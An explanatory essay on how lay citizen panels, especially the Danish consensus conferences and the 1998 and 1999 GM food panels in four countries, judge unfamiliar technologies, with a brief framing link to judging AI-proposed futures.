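# How Lay Panels Judge Unfamiliar Technologies, and What This Shows About Judging Futures Proposed by AI

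## How lay panels on new technologies work and how their judgment can be tested

A lay panel on technology is a group of people who are not specialists in the technology and do not represent any organised interest in it. They read about the new technology, question experts, and then say whether and how their society should use it. Governments and researchers have convened such panels since 1987, on subjects from gene technology to artificial intelligence. Lay panels are a type of mini-public, a small group of citizens whom an organiser selects to learn about an issue and deliberate on it.

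An organiser asks panelists whether a world containing some new technology would be good, though nobody has lived in that world. A patient choosing between two old drugs can talk to people who took them, but a panelist has to rely on forecasts, other people's arguments and some sense of what matters in life. Waiting for experience has its own drawback, since people often understand the social effects of a technology only once it has become entrenched (Sclove 2010, *Reinventing Technology Assessment*). Sclove gives the example of a suburban resident who decides against a power mower because of the noise. A few neighbours buy one anyway, so the resident has to hear the noise regardless, gives in and buys one too. Asking the resident in advance whether they wanted a power mower would have revealed very little about how noisy the street would become.

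People judging a future designed by an AI system would face the same difficulty, and it would probably be worse if the system understood the proposal better than they did. Lay panels are one of the few organised settings in which researchers have watched people attempt this kind of judgment.

### How citizens came into technology assessment

Technology assessment, the systematic study of what a technology is likely to do to a society, began as expert advice to parliaments. Hennen and Nierling's *Taking Stock of TA in Europe and Abroad* traces the name to 1967, when the American congressman Emilio Daddario introduced a bill on it. Congress founded its Office of Technology Assessment in 1972. Legislators mostly wanted experts of their own. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* quotes Representative Chuck Mosher's complaint that Congress was "constantly outmanned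 and outgunned" by the executive agencies. The office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents before Congress stopped funding it in 1995. Some critics had found it slow. Others thought it had too few ways of hearing from the public and dealt unevenly with ethical and social questions.

Sclove, a long-standing promoter of citizen panels in the United States, takes the complaints about ethics and the public further. He argues that every assessment involves value-based choices about which effects count. Experts differ from the general population in their values, material interests and life experience, so even a committee of experts who disagree with one another leaves out much of what other people care about. He adds that citizens have a democratic right to a say, that they know things about daily life that analysts miss, and that a citizen panel takes 2 to 12 months,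 while the office's assessments typically took two years. He recommends participatory technology assessment, in which citizens take part in appraising a technology's likely effects and desirability.

Denmark developed the best-known form of lay panel. Its parliament set up the Danish Board of Technology in 1985 to stimulate public debate, at a time when people were worried about technologies such as nuclear energy. According to *Lay Citizen Deliberations* (Hendriks 2005), the board took an American format from 1977, in which experts met to assess medical technologies, and put lay citizens at the centre of it. The first such conference, on gene technology, took place in 1987.

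Even if Sclove is right that experts have no special standing on questions of value, lay people may still judge badly. A panel could misunderstand the technology or let its organisers lead it to a conclusion. The risk depends partly on how the organisers run the panel.

### Four formats

In a consensus conference, about 10 to 16 people prepare over weekends, question experts in public and write a joint report. In the Danish version, as Sclove describes it, a public board commissions a background paper, which is screened by a steering committee that typically includes a scientist, an industry researcher, a trade unionist and someone from a public interest group. The panel reads the paper and writes questions, and the board then assembles experts to answer them. At the four-day conference, each expert speaks for 20 to 30 minutes, and on the second day the panel cross-examines them all. The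 experts then leave while the panel writes its report, which is usually 15 to 30 pages long and notes any points on which members could not agree. On the last day the experts may correct plain factual errors but may not comment on the substance. *The Danish Consensus Conference* (2026) stresses that agreement is supposed to emerge from discussion, without voting or bargaining. Participedia, an online catalogue of participation projects, counts more than 20 of these conferences before the Danish government dissolved the board in 2011. A private foundation continues the board's work.

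Ned Crosby devised the citizens' jury in the United States in 1971. Some 12 to 25 people hear witnesses, who are experts or advocates that give a presentation and take questions. After several days, the jurors answer a set question, often by vote. The term is used loosely, and in *Models of representative deliberative processes*, a survey for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Česnulaitytė also counts Canadian "reference panels" and some self-described citizens' assemblies as citizens' juries. This helps explain why the average jury in the survey has 34 members.

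James Fishkin's deliberative poll, from 1988, works quite differently. Organisers survey a large random sample, invite its members to a weekend of discussion, and send them balanced briefing materials (the documents, films or talks that give participants their first account of the subject). Participants join randomly assigned small groups with trained moderators and question competing experts and politicians. Then they answer the original survey questions again. They write no report, so the result is the change in the percentage of participants giving each answer. In a South Korean poll of 2011, for example, agreement that the country should possess nuclear weapons fell from 53 to 34 percent, according to Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*.

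Public dialogue is common in Britain, where Sciencewise, a government-funded programme started in 2004, supports it. Organisers hold a series of facilitated workshops and report the participants' views to a ministry or research funder. Under the 2018 principles in Sciencewise's *The Government's Approach to Public Dialogue on Science and Technology*, a dialogue informs decisions without making them, and the officials who commission it must be willing to change their minds. The principles also rule out dialogues held simply to win support for a policy that officials have already settled.

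Most of the averages below come from Česnulaitytė, whose data cover 289 processes commissioned by public authorities. That survey doesn't list British public dialogue separately. The closest type it includes is the "citizens' dialogue".

| Format | Recruitment | Size | Length | Sources of information | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus conference | Invitations to a random sample, or advertisements; organisers choose among those who reply | About 10 to 16 | Two preparatory weekends, then three or four days | Background paper; experts who answer the panel's questions | Joint written report |
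| Citizens' jury | Random selection with demographic balancing | About 12 to 25; OECD average 34 | Three to six days in a row, or about four days over seven weeks | Briefing; witnesses | Recommendations or an answer to a set question, often by vote |
| Deliberative poll | Random sample takes a survey, then receives an invitation | Average 226, range 62 to 669 | Average 1.6 days | Balanced briefing; competing experts and politicians | Survey answers before and after; no joint report |
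| Public dialogue | Organisers seek a diverse group; some participants select themselves | From a few dozen to over 1,000 | A series of workshops; OECD citizens' dialogues average 2.1 days | Briefing; scientists and policy makers in the room | Organisers' report of views, including disagreements |

### Choosing the panel and running the room

Chance only partly decides who joins a randomly selected panel. Sclove reports that the Danish board would invite about 2,000 people, receive 100 to 200 one-page letters of interest, and pick about 15 applicants who roughly matched the population and had no particular stake in the topic. At least nine in ten of those invited therefore did not apply. Canadian organisers use a larger "civic lottery", in which they post 10,000 to 20,000 letters and then hold a second draw among the volunteers, stratified so that the final group reflects the population's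 demographics. Hendriks argues that random selection is still more likely to produce open-minded people with no party line than pure self-selection, where the organiser takes whoever turns up. Random selection also produces variety. The Open University's *Consensus conferences* reports that a 16-member British panel of 1994 included a road sweeper, an airline pilot, a school student and a retired engineer.

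Stratification can balance a panel by age and sex, but it does much less to correct for differences in people's willingness to give up several days to talk about technology. Those who are willing may well hold particular views of it. Deliberative polls handle this problem better than the other formats because the organisers survey people before inviting them and can compare those who came with those who stayed at home.

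Small panels also vary by chance. If a population is evenly split over a technology and an organiser draws panels of 15 people at random, about 30 percent of the panels will lean at least two to one in one direction before anyone has spoken. With 226 people, this practically never happens. Hendriks accordingly describes the members of a consensus conference as demographically diverse and does not claim that they are statistically representative. The split among 15 people is weak evidence of what a nation thinks, so if their report is valuable, it is mostly for the reasons it gives.

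The facilitator should be impartial, trained and not an expert in the topic. The facilitator helps the panelists work together and keeps the experts to the rules and the questions. A separate advisory committee usually oversees the briefing materials and the list of presenters. Practitioners disagree about how much facilitation is good. Peter Dienel, who invented the German planning cell (about 25 people who work mostly in groups of five), left out group-building because he thought such exercises gave organisers a chance to manipulate people. Česnulaitytė worries that confident members will dominate a group with no facilitator. *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) compared 19 forums and found that group-building made the biggest difference to how well participants reasoned together, above all on complex issues. This is evidence against Dienel on the quality of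 reasoning, but it doesn't settle his worry about manipulation, because a facilitator can improve a discussion and still bias it.

### Six tests of a considered judgment

Fishkin's centre uses "considered judgment" for what people reach once they have taken the trouble to learn about an issue. Comparing panels requires something stricter. A verdict counts here as a considered judgment if a panel reaches it after learning and discussion and it meets six tests:

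1. The panelists understand the relevant facts.
2. Their reasons bear on their verdict.
3. They tell different uses of the technology apart.
4. Similar panels reach similar verdicts.
5. The verdict does not merely follow the briefing, the witnesses or the sponsor.
6. The verdict stands up when people later experience the technology.

Understanding is the easiest to check. Researchers can quiz panelists before and after, as they did at a 2008 American forum on nanotechnology. But someone has to decide which facts are relevant enough to include.

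It is harder to tell whether reasons affect the verdict. Sceptics such as the political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels think people mostly follow intuition and then look for reasons to support the conclusion they already hold. Niemeyer and colleagues built a measure, the Deliberative Reason Index, to test whether reasons matter. Each participant sorts some 20 to 40 statements about the issue from "most agree" to "most disagree", and separately ranks a handful of policy options. For every pair of participants, the researchers then calculate one correlation between their views on the statements and another between their rankings. In a group that reasons well, the two correlations should roughly match. One case was an Australian jury on a road through the Daintree rainforest, with five options ranging from laying bitumen to closing the road. If two jurors had agreed on nearly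 every statement about erosion, tourism and access, but one had wanted bitumen and the other closure, something outside their stated considerations would have influenced at least one of them. The index rose during deliberation in the vast majority of the 19 forums.

That is better evidence than a change of opinion, because opinions also move when discussion pushes a group towards an extreme. The 19-point shift in the Korean poll could therefore reflect either good reasoning or conformity.

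The third test is whether a panel tells different uses of a technology apart, which shows whether its verdict is more than a general feeling about the technology. People who simply like or dislike "biotechnology" will give much the same answer about a medicine, a crop and a pet. Framing is the choice of question, options and comparisons within which a panel deliberates, and it can make this test impossible to apply. A yes-or-no question, for example, gives a panel no way to distinguish between uses. The Sciencewise principles suggest starting with how the country should meet its energy needs rather than whether it should build nuclear power stations. A broader question like this also lets a panel give a conditional verdict, accepting a technology or a step towards it only if stated conditions are met.

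A single panel cannot show that similar panels would agree with it, and they might not. *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?* (Hu, Whiting and Bernstein, 2021) cites earlier work suggesting that chance events early in a discussion can lead to different judgments on similar cases. Planning cells come closest to a built-in check. A Bavarian project on consumer protection in 2001 and 2002, for example, put 425 people through 18 cells with an identical programme. But the organisers of planning cells merge the results into one citizens' report, which suits the client but tends to obscure how the cells compared. Hendriks puts the cost of one consensus conference at $70,000 to $200,000, which probably helps explain why few sponsors pay for a second one to check the first.

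Critics have challenged lay panels most strongly on the fifth test, independence from the briefing, the witnesses and the sponsor. *Between Consensus and Citizens* (Marris and Joly, 1999) repeats an earlier critic's questions about who decides who participates, who decides what the issues are, and what counts as relevant knowledge. Danish-style panels, for instance, choose their own experts, but only from a list that a management committee gives them. The strongest charge is engineered consent, meaning that a sponsor designs the exercise to approve what the sponsor already wants. But panels sometimes resist. In a New Jersey project on sewage sludge in 1988 and 1989, the citizens came to distrust the outside organisers, rejected them and the facilitators, and wrote their own report.

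A panel that learns from its briefing that a bridge is unsafe, and votes to close it, has followed the briefing and done nothing wrong. The problem arises when a panel merely follows its briefing, so that an equally accurate briefing with a different selection of facts would have reversed its verdict.

An invented case shows how a panel can pass the first test and fail the fifth. A company wants to install roadside cameras that detect drowsy drivers from their eye movements. It pays for a panel of 15 and gives the members an accurate booklet on how the cameras work, how often they make mistakes and how many crashes they prevent. The panelists average nine out of ten on a quiz about the booklet and approve the cameras by 13 to 2. A second panel gets the same booklet plus two pages, also accurate, on who keeps the recordings and how many crashes a cheap rumble strip would prevent. Its members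 score just as well but reject the cameras by 11 to 4. The first panel understood what it was given, but its verdict depended on what the company had left out.

The first panel might pass other tests too. Ten more panels given the company's booklet would probably also approve the cameras, so the verdict would look repeatable. The panelists' reasons would also be consistent: crashes are bad and the cameras prevent them, so the cameras should be installed. Niemeyer and colleagues argue that undue influence from expert framing should not raise their index, but it is hard to see how the index alone would reveal the two missing pages. Independence doesn't guarantee sound judgment either, since a panel can reject its sponsor's view out of ignorance.

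Later experience can test only part of a panel's verdict. Most verdicts combine a forecast (this treatment will prevent a disease) with a valuation (preventing it is worth using genetic material from a third person). Results can show whether the forecast was right, but not whether the valuation was. Weeks (2026), in *Sciencewise*, presents mitochondrial donation, an IVF technique for preventing an inherited disease, as a success for public dialogue. More than 1,000 members of the public gave their views in a 2012 exercise, and Parliament legalised the technique in 2015. When news outlets reported in 2025 that eight healthy babies had been born, there was little of the earlier alarm about "three-parent" children. Weeks, who directs the Sciencewise programme, gives the dialogue part of the credit. That may be right, but people would also have reacted quietly if they had grown used to the idea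 or stopped paying attention.

Organisers of consensus conferences presume that panelists' opinions may change during the process but their fundamental values will not. The Open University's *Achieving public dialogue* notes that it is hard to separate the two, or to measure how values shift over time. The presumption is reasonable over a few weekends but much less so over thirty years of living with a technology, which may itself change people's values. Suppose a panel rejects household robots, the government allows them anyway, and the panelists' grandchildren are fond of them. The panel may have been wrong, or growing up with robots may have shaped what the grandchildren like, and asking the grandchildren will not settle which. Verdicts against a technology are also hard to test when governments act on them, because nobody experiences what the panel rejected unless another country goes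 ahead with it.

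## The Danish consensus conferences on gene technology

The Danish Board of Technology ran 22 consensus conferences between 1987 and 2002. Six were about genes in crops, animals or people. The board used much the same procedure throughout, so Denmark is one of the few countries with a series of lay panels that judged related technologies in roughly the same way.

### One conference from start to finish

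The conference on genetically modified (GM) food ran from 12 to 15 March 1999. GM products were gaining ground in Danish supermarkets, but the public was still sceptical of them. The Danish Board of Technology wanted to know why people were sceptical and what the country should do about GM food, according to the foreword of its *Documento finale della Conferenza di Consenso sui cibi geneticamente modificati* (1999), an Italian translation of the panel's report.

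The board usually chose its topics through a yearly consultation, in which organisations and individuals could make suggestions. Hendriks adds that a member of parliament or a parliamentary committee sometimes asked for a conference directly.

The board next recruited the panel, using a method that changed over the years. Sclove, in a 1995 essay for the Context Institute, describes newspaper advertisements that asked volunteers to write in. By 2002 the board was sending invitations to about 1,000 randomly selected adults, according to its own description, preserved in the Co-Intelligence Institute's *Consensus Conference*. A letter may prompt people to apply who would not have noticed an advertisement or cared enough to answer it. The 1999 panel had seven women and seven men, from the suburbs of Copenhagen to small towns in Jutland.

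The panelists wrote their questions over the two preparatory weekends. Several of the 1999 questions were ones a food safety agency would ask, such as those about allergies, antibiotic resistance and the spread of genes to wild plants. But the panel also asked how Denmark could prevent a few companies from controlling the supply, price and quality of GM food. European approval rules covered risks to health and the environment but not market power, so a panel that kept to the official agenda would probably not have asked this question.

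The panel then picked 13 experts from the planning committee's list. They included plant scientists, food regulators, the president of Greenpeace Denmark, an analyst from the organic farming association and the head of the patent department at the food company Danisco Ingredients.

After the experts' talks and the cross-examination, in which the audience could also ask questions, the panel withdrew to write. It usually discussed a first draft late that evening. Small groups then reworked the answers, and the whole panel looked for wording that everyone could accept. On the last day the panelists presented the document to the experts, the audience and the press. The board then sent it to members of parliament with the experts' written papers.

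When panels write late into the night, tired members may accept a sentence that they would have contested the next morning. The panels deliberated in private, so nobody outside the room can tell how often this happened.

### Four verdicts

The board timed its first conference, on gene technology in industry and agriculture, to coincide with a 1987 parliamentary debate. Parliament then excluded animals from the national gene technology research programme for 1987 to 1990. Levidow (2009), in *Democratizing Agri-Biotechnology*, describes this as parliament accepting one of the panel's key recommendations.

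The exclusion did not cover all genetic research on animals. The research committee's report, Folketinget's *Betænkning over Forslag til folketingsbeslutning* (1987), ruled out support for genetic manipulation of humans and higher animals but still allowed experiments on animals at the level of cells. On this point the committee referred to an advisory council on the ethics of keeping farm animals and did not mention the lay panel. The environmental group Noah had also written to the committee that March, complaining about cloning and about growth hormones for dairy cows. The panel may well have helped bring about the exclusion, but others were pushing in the same direction.

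The 1987 decision also gave the board 3 million kroner for public information and technology assessment. Levidow reports that by 1990 the board and the Danish Adult Education Association had supported more than 500 local meetings on biotechnology. Levidow thinks the conference had its deeper effect through this wider debate, which made Danish regulators answer publicly for how GM crops would affect farming and herbicide use.

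In 1992 a panel judged what the board called "technological animals". The panel found it "entirely unacceptable" to engineer new pets, but ethical to use the same methods on animals to develop a treatment for human cancer. Sclove reports that the conclusions influenced later legislation. Klüver (1998), in *Consensus conferences and technological animals*, writes that lay panelists do as good a job as an ethicist could and have political credibility that no single academic can have. Klüver worked for the board, and so had an interest in praising its panels.

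The 1992 verdict passes the third test of a considered judgment, since the panel judged the same methods differently for different uses. This shows that the panel was not reacting to the word "gene". But pets and cancer are easy to judge differently, and someone who had thought about the matter for five minutes might well have given the same answer. The verdict therefore doesn't show much about what several days of learning added.

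At the gene therapy conference of September 1995, the Danish Board of Technology asked whether Denmark should allow the treatment, which adds genetic material to a patient's cells to treat disease. The board's *Consensus Conference on Gene Therapy* (1995) notes that doctors first tested gene therapy on humans in 1990 and that the board expected more than 100 tests in 1995 alone. According to Participedia, the panel had 11 members.

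This conference is weaker evidence on the third test because researchers and politicians had already drawn the main distinctions. Det Etiske Råd (1999), the Danish Council of Ethics, describes an international agreement on two conditions. Doctors were to treat only body cells, not eggs or sperm, so that no change would pass to later generations, and they were to treat serious illness, not improve healthy people. A majority of the council endorsed both conditions on 23 August 1995, a month before the panel met. A panel can understand and repeat a distinction from the public debate without showing that it could have drawn the distinction itself.

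In 1995 the experts gave the panel an answer that was true but could mislead. They said that patents cannot cover medical treatments. This was correct for Danish practice, because European patent law excluded methods of treating the human body. But the law did allow patents on products used in a treatment, and in March 1995 the United States had granted a patent on a whole method of gene therapy, in which doctors take cells out of a patient, alter them and put them back. The board's introduction to the conference report lists the cost of gene therapy among the open questions. Anyone who took the experts' answer to mean that patents would not affect the price would have been badly wrong. The rule that experts may correct factual errors would not have helped, because the answer contained no error. Lay people are unlikely to ask about an American patent they don't know exists, so another expert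 with a reason to mention it has to bring it up.

By 1999 patents were at the centre of the panel's report. The panelists neither approved nor rejected GM food as such. They found that it offered consumers few direct advantages or none so far, though advantages might appear in the long run, and they attached a long list of conditions:

- Authorities should assess each product separately, and an approval should last at most seven years before a new review.
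- Patents should run for only five years, companies should lose patents they do not use, and developing countries should have free use of the technology.
- The government should ban the commercial use of "traitor" genes, a name at the time for inserted genes that let a company control a plant's traits.
- Labels should tell buyers whether a producer had used gene technology at any stage, even if no trace of it remained in the food.
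- All producers should pay into a fund for damage, because it would often be hard to prove which company had caused it.

The panel drew much finer distinctions here than the one between a pet and a cancer treatment. It treated different genes in the same crop differently, and it separated the safety of eating a food from the effects of growing it. It wrote that it was hard to say whether eating GM food carried more risk than eating other new foods. For growing, it said farmers need to set aside refuges (areas without the modified crop, which slow the spread of resistance in pests), and that this would be difficult on small Danish fields. It also said nobody at the conference had been able to state clearly how much insecticide the modified plants produced. If they produced more than farmers normally sprayed, the panel reasoned, the case for growing them in Denmark would be weaker. This is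 good evidence on the second test, whether reasons bear on the verdict, because the panelists said which missing fact would change their minds and in which direction.

Citizens in Australia and Canada deliberated on GM food in the same month. The Danish dispute continued after the panels reported. *Debating the future of genetically modified plants* (Borch and Rasmussen, 2003) found the national debate deadlocked, with experts and interest groups in opposing camps and the public taking little part. Their two-year study drew on 112 replies from people with expertise or an interest in GM crops. It ended with a workshop that picked out three starting points for a better debate: a broad view of risk, international rules that make allowance for developing countries, and a better way of arguing about risk. The 14 lay people had written about the first two in 1999. This overlap suggests that they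 had picked out issues that specialists also thought important, though it doesn't prove special insight, since they had presumably met both issues in the public debate.

### Facts from experts, values from citizens

In the Danish procedure, experts supply facts and citizens supply values. The title of the 1995 gene therapy report, *Genterapi – hvad kan man? Hvad vil vi?* ("Gene therapy: what can be done? What do we want?"), reflects this division.

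There is a good case for this division. A botanist is better placed than a layperson to find out whether a gene spreads from a crop to its wild relatives, because the answer doesn't depend on what anyone wants. But whether the spread matters enough to give up the crop depends on what people care about, which is Sclove's reason for bringing citizens in. The Open University gives the usual reason for letting lay panelists speak for the public on such matters, which is that they have no political or professional stake in the outcome. The division also prevents scientists from using their credentials to overrule the panel's priorities, and prevents the panel from settling factual questions by agreement.

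In practice the board did not keep strictly to it. The experts' papers include *Genterapi, moral og menneskesyn* ("Gene therapy, morality and the view of human beings", 1995), so experts were advising on values as well.

Brian Wynne, a British sociologist of science, bases a more serious objection on the case of sheep farmers in Cumbria, north-west England. In 1986 rain carried radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl reactor accident onto their hills, and the government banned them from moving or slaughtering their sheep. Officials expected the ban to last three weeks because their scientists thought the caesium would soon bind to the soil and stay out of the grass, as it does in clay. But the soil there is acid and peaty, so the grass kept taking up caesium and the sheep kept eating it. Restrictions on some farms lasted for decades.

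The farmers knew things about sheep that the scientists had missed. Researchers fenced some animals into small plots to test whether spreading a clay mineral on the land would reduce the contamination. Farmers warned that penned hill sheep would lose condition and spoil the results, and the researchers later abandoned the experiment for that reason. On Wynne's account, the scientists presented their advice as settled fact when it relied on assumptions about soil and farming, and local people could see some of those assumptions because they lived with the consequences. According to Horst and Irwin (2010), in *Nations at Ease with Radical Knowledge*, Wynne later concluded more broadly that early public involvement should challenge the unacknowledged social and cultural side of scientific knowledge, and that organisers misunderstand it when they use it to predict and manage trouble.

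The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans replied in 2002 that scientists should have listened to the farmers because the farmers were experts. They had no certificates, but they had spent their working lives with hill sheep. A London shopkeeper would have had nothing to add about how sheep behave in a pen. Collins and Evans would leave technical questions to people with expertise, certified or not, and give every citizen a say in the political decision that follows.

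A Danish panelist is far more like the shopkeeper than the farmer. The board wanted people without significant knowledge of the topic and tried to screen out hidden experts. A panel recruited this way cannot correct scientists as the farmers did, so it has to find any faults in expert advice by some other means.

### The economists of 2003

The best evidence on how a panel might do that comes from outside gene technology. In May 2003 the board held a four-day conference on environmental economics, which puts a price on environmental harms and benefits so that officials can weigh them against costs. Denmark's centre-right government, in office since 2001, had promised "more environment for money" and set up an institute for such analysis under Bjørn Lomborg, a statistician whose attacks on environmentalist claims had made him controversial. For *Experts on public trial* (2007), Blok followed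 the conference from the audience, read its documents and interviewed the board's project coordinator.

Nine of the 19 experts were economists by training. The rest included natural scientists, political scientists, a representative of a nature conservation group and an environmental sociologist. The panel largely kept to the usual division in its questions, putting science in one block and "ethics and culture" in another, so economists answered the technical questions and other people dealt with the ethics.

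The discount rate didn't fit into either block. Economists use it to give future costs and benefits less weight. Suppose pollution will do 1 million kroner of damage in 50 years. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, that damage counts as about 228,000 kroner today. At 6 percent it counts as about 54,000, and at zero it counts in full. Spending 100,000 kroner now to prevent the damage is therefore worthwhile at 3 percent but not at 6. This seemingly technical choice largely determines how much the interests of people living in 50 years count.

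The economists discussed the discount rate only in scientific terms. The sociologist, who had worked with the survey methods economists use to value nature, proposed setting it at zero, knowing this would wreck the calculations. The economists had to respond, and they revealed how much they disagreed with one another. The panel's statement emphasized this disagreement. Blok reports that the panelists worried about manipulation, since an analyst can often get a desired answer by choosing the rate, and that they wanted the profession to agree on one.

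Overall, they accepted environmental economics as a useful practical tool on the condition that its users stated uncertainties publicly, worked with other disciplines and left ethical decisions to politicians. Blok thinks the briefing materials partly explain this acceptance, because they opened with the assumption that environmental economics would become more influential, which made outright rejection look unrealistic.

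The panel seems to have accepted the sociologist's account of the problem but chosen a milder remedy. Its statement repeated parts of the sociologist's talk almost word for word, and some economists complained afterwards that the citizens "would not listen". The coordinator said the panelists had lost respect for the economists because the economists were unable to listen to *them*. The panel did not adopt the sociologist's proposal of a zero rate, and it did not reject the method, so it seems to have used its own judgment rather than just following its most persuasive witness. Blok has to infer this from what the panelists wrote, because there is no record of their discussions.

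The Danish record supports Collins and Evans on who has technical knowledge, and Wynne on what expert advice contains. None of the panels corrected a scientist from its own experience. The 2003 panel seems to have been aware of this limit, since it wanted other scientists, not lay reviewers, to carry out the outside checks it requested on the economists. But the panels of 1999 and 2003 both recognised that experts had given them values mixed in with facts. The 1999 panel wrote that the experts' disagreement about the dangers of GM crops was partly ideological. Under a strict division of labour, the panelists would have had to take the experts' facts as given, and they would have missed this.

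They needed help to see it, however. In 2003 the representatives of the conservation group and the Council of Ethics also criticised the economists' values, but Blok judges that their points were easy to dismiss as vague. The more effective criticism came from the sociologist and one of the natural scientists, who both knew the technical side. A panel that heard only economists might have accepted the discount rate as a technical detail, much as the answer about patents could have seemed complete in 1995. The panel's judgement therefore depends heavily on who selects the witnesses. Health Canada, in a guide to public involvement, mentions an evaluation of a Danish panel that found public interest advocates not assertive enough, a weakness the procedure could not make up for.

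### From parliament's board to a private foundation

The board's panels never had the power to decide anything. Joss (1998) surveyed and interviewed members of parliament for *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, and concluded that citizen participation should assist political decision-making, not replace it. The board claimed some successes, including a ban on using gene tests in hiring and insurance contracts. After the 1989 conference on food irradiation, parliament adopted a policy against irradiating any food except dry spices.

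Politicians found other recommendations easier to ignore. Levidow argues that in the late 1990s Danish demands for a say over the direction of farming ended up as stricter regulation of physical risks, so the rules largely did not address the 1999 panel's complaint about monopolies. In 2003 the parliamentary group on environmental policy did not discuss the panel's statement, which the project coordinator called unusual and disappointing. Blok attributes this to the government's existing commitment to environmental economics.

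The government ended the board's public funding and dissolved it in 2011, and a private operator, the Danish Board of Technology Foundation, has run consensus conferences since then, according to Participedia's *Danish Consensus Conference* (2020). The foundation can still send a panel's report to members of parliament, but members no longer have a public board of their own to commission one from.

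## Genetically modified food before citizen panels in many countries

An Australian panel gave its verdict on GM food on 12 March 1999, the day the Danish conference opened, and a Canadian panel reported the same month. Comparing these panels provides a rough version of the fourth test, whether similar panels reach similar verdicts. Marris and Joly counted at least 19 consensus conferences held outside Denmark by the end of 1999, ten of them on GM organisms in food and farming.

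Marris and Joly attribute this sudden interest to the trouble governments faced after large GM harvests of soya, maize and cotton reached the world market in 1996. Campaigners protested, and expert committees could no longer settle the matter. The panels therefore met at roughly the same stage, when companies had already started selling the products. But most met during a public dispute, so their verdicts may be weaker evidence of how citizens judge a technology that hardly anyone has heard of.

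### Four verdicts side by side

A consumers' association and the Australian Museum organised the Australian conference in Canberra's Old Parliament House, and philanthropists and the chemical industry helped fund it. Fourteen citizens cross-examined 13 expert witnesses, and Renouf (1999), one of the organisers, circulated a summary of their recommendations the next day. newDemocracy, an Australian organisation that promotes citizen panels, adds that the panel wanted companies to pay a substantial licence fee to cover insurance and the cost of regulation.

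In Canada, 15 citizens took part in a University of Calgary conference called "Designer Genes at the Dinner Table". They signed their names to the final report, *Canadian Citizens' Conference On Food Biotechnology* (Warner, Ryan and colleagues). Duckworth (1999) listed their recommendations in a farming newspaper article, *Suggestions for safer biotech*.

France had held its conference in June 1998. The parliamentary office for technology assessment organised it in six months, about half the time the Danish board considers necessary, because the government feared the United States would not wait longer for a decision on its GM exports. The panel questioned 27 experts and then wrote its report in a 20-hour overnight session. Many observers summed up the result as "yes, but".

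| | Denmark, March 1999 | Canada, March 1999 | Australia, March 1999 | France, June 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Product by product, for seven years at most | Regulated use, with an independent advisory committee and a code of ethics | Only under a new independent regulator that considers more than science | Regulated use, with representatives of society in the regulatory system |
| Labelling | Wherever a producer used gene technology at any stage | An "effective" labelling policy | All GM food | Clear and reliable labels; separate supply chains |
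| Moratorium | No general halt; a ban on commercial use of "traitor" genes | None listed | No new releases or unlabelled imports until Australia has a regulator, a labelling system and a position on trade | Part of the panel wanted one until the state met the panel's conditions |
| Liability | A damage fund that all producers pay into | None listed | A specific liability regime; a licence fee that pays for insurance | New laws on responsibility for later harm |
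| Corporate control | Five-year patents; loss of unused patents | Federal monitoring of concentration; a review of patent law | An inquiry by the competition regulator | Criticism of multinationals; no recommendation on patents |

None of the four panels rejected GM food outright. They all wanted labels and better regulation, and worried about the power of large companies. Marris and Joly regard such conditional verdicts as typical of consensus conferences. Almost everyone involved in France had expected a plain yes or no, partly because the organisers had chosen not to read any earlier panel's report, for fear that it would influence them. The French verdict is a more useful check on the others because the organisers were not working towards a result they had seen elsewhere.

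The panels agreed on some specific points. The French and Canadian panels both objected to antibiotic-resistance marker genes, which scientists insert alongside the gene they want to identify the cells that have taken it up. The Australian panel rejected "substantial equivalence", the principle that a GM food counts as conventional if its composition, flavour and other physical properties are the same. The Danish panel took much the same position by asking for labels even on food that contained no trace of gene technology.

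Einsiedel, Jelsøe and Breck (2001), in *Publics at the technology table*, compared the three conferences of March 1999 and concluded that the consensus conference "travels well" between countries. This finding is about the format, which can work in three countries even when their panels disagree. Most of the panels' shared conclusions were also fairly easy to agree on. People with doubts about a food usually want it labelled, whether or not they have spent three days listening to experts.

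The panels agreed less on what should happen before their conditions were met. The Australian panel wanted to stop new releases until then. Part of the French panel also wanted a moratorium, but neither the Danish report nor Duckworth's Canadian list includes a general one.

Even this comparison depends on who describes the verdicts. *Deliberative Impacts* (Goodin and Dryzek, 2006) says the Australian panel recommended caution but no ban or moratorium. Renouf's summary and newDemocracy both include the halt on new releases, so that description seems wrong unless "moratorium" means something broader than a temporary stop. CSIRO (1999), Australia's national research organisation, praised the Australian report as sensible and presented the new regulator as its main recommendation. French campaigners, by contrast, often quoted their own panel's words about a moratorium without the condition attached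 to them. A researcher who relied on press releases could easily overestimate or underestimate how much the panels' reports agree.

### Why some panels wanted a halt

The panels' conclusions did not follow national mood. The Australian panel asked for a halt and the Danish panel did not, although the Sydney Morning Herald had reported before the Australian conference that concern in Australia was nowhere near as intense as in Europe, where activists regularly ripped up GM crops. Goodin and Dryzek also describe public debate in Australia up to then as minimal.

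Existing law probably explains more. Australia's federal and state governments had failed to agree on a national regulatory system, so the panel asked for a regulator and wanted no new releases until there was one. Denmark already had European approval rules. Panelists in both countries could have believed that nobody should sell GM food without a proper regulator, but only the Australians would have needed to ask for a halt.

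The news also affected what the panels discussed. The French panel made no recommendation on patents, probably because its members hadn't heard much about them rather than because they cared less than the Danes. Patents entered the French debate only in the summer of 1998, after the European Union adopted a directive on them and newspapers ran stories about "Terminator" technology (another name for the "traitor" genes that worried the Danes). By March 1999, the Danish panel had detailed proposals on both patents and Terminator technology.

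The witnesses may have had some influence too. In France, several scientists, Green politicians, campaigners and members of a left-wing farmers' union urged the panel to recommend a moratorium, and Marris and Joly think this probably encouraged it. In Canberra, a representative of Monsanto, the main company selling GM seed, treated the panelists as people who needed instruction and reassurance, and according to Goodin and Dryzek they reacted with hostility. The Western Producer's *Citizens' panel grapples with biotech food* (1999) reported that a plant breeder in Calgary argued that genetic engineering probably makes the same sorts of changes as traditional breeding. We can't tell whether milder witnesses led to Canada's milder verdict, because the Calgary panel heard critics as well, and nobody ran a second Calgary panel without the plant breeder. Mohr's *A new policy-making instrument?*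 (2003) focuses on the organisers, tracing how their documents, money and relationships with participants helped to produce the Australian panel's common statement.

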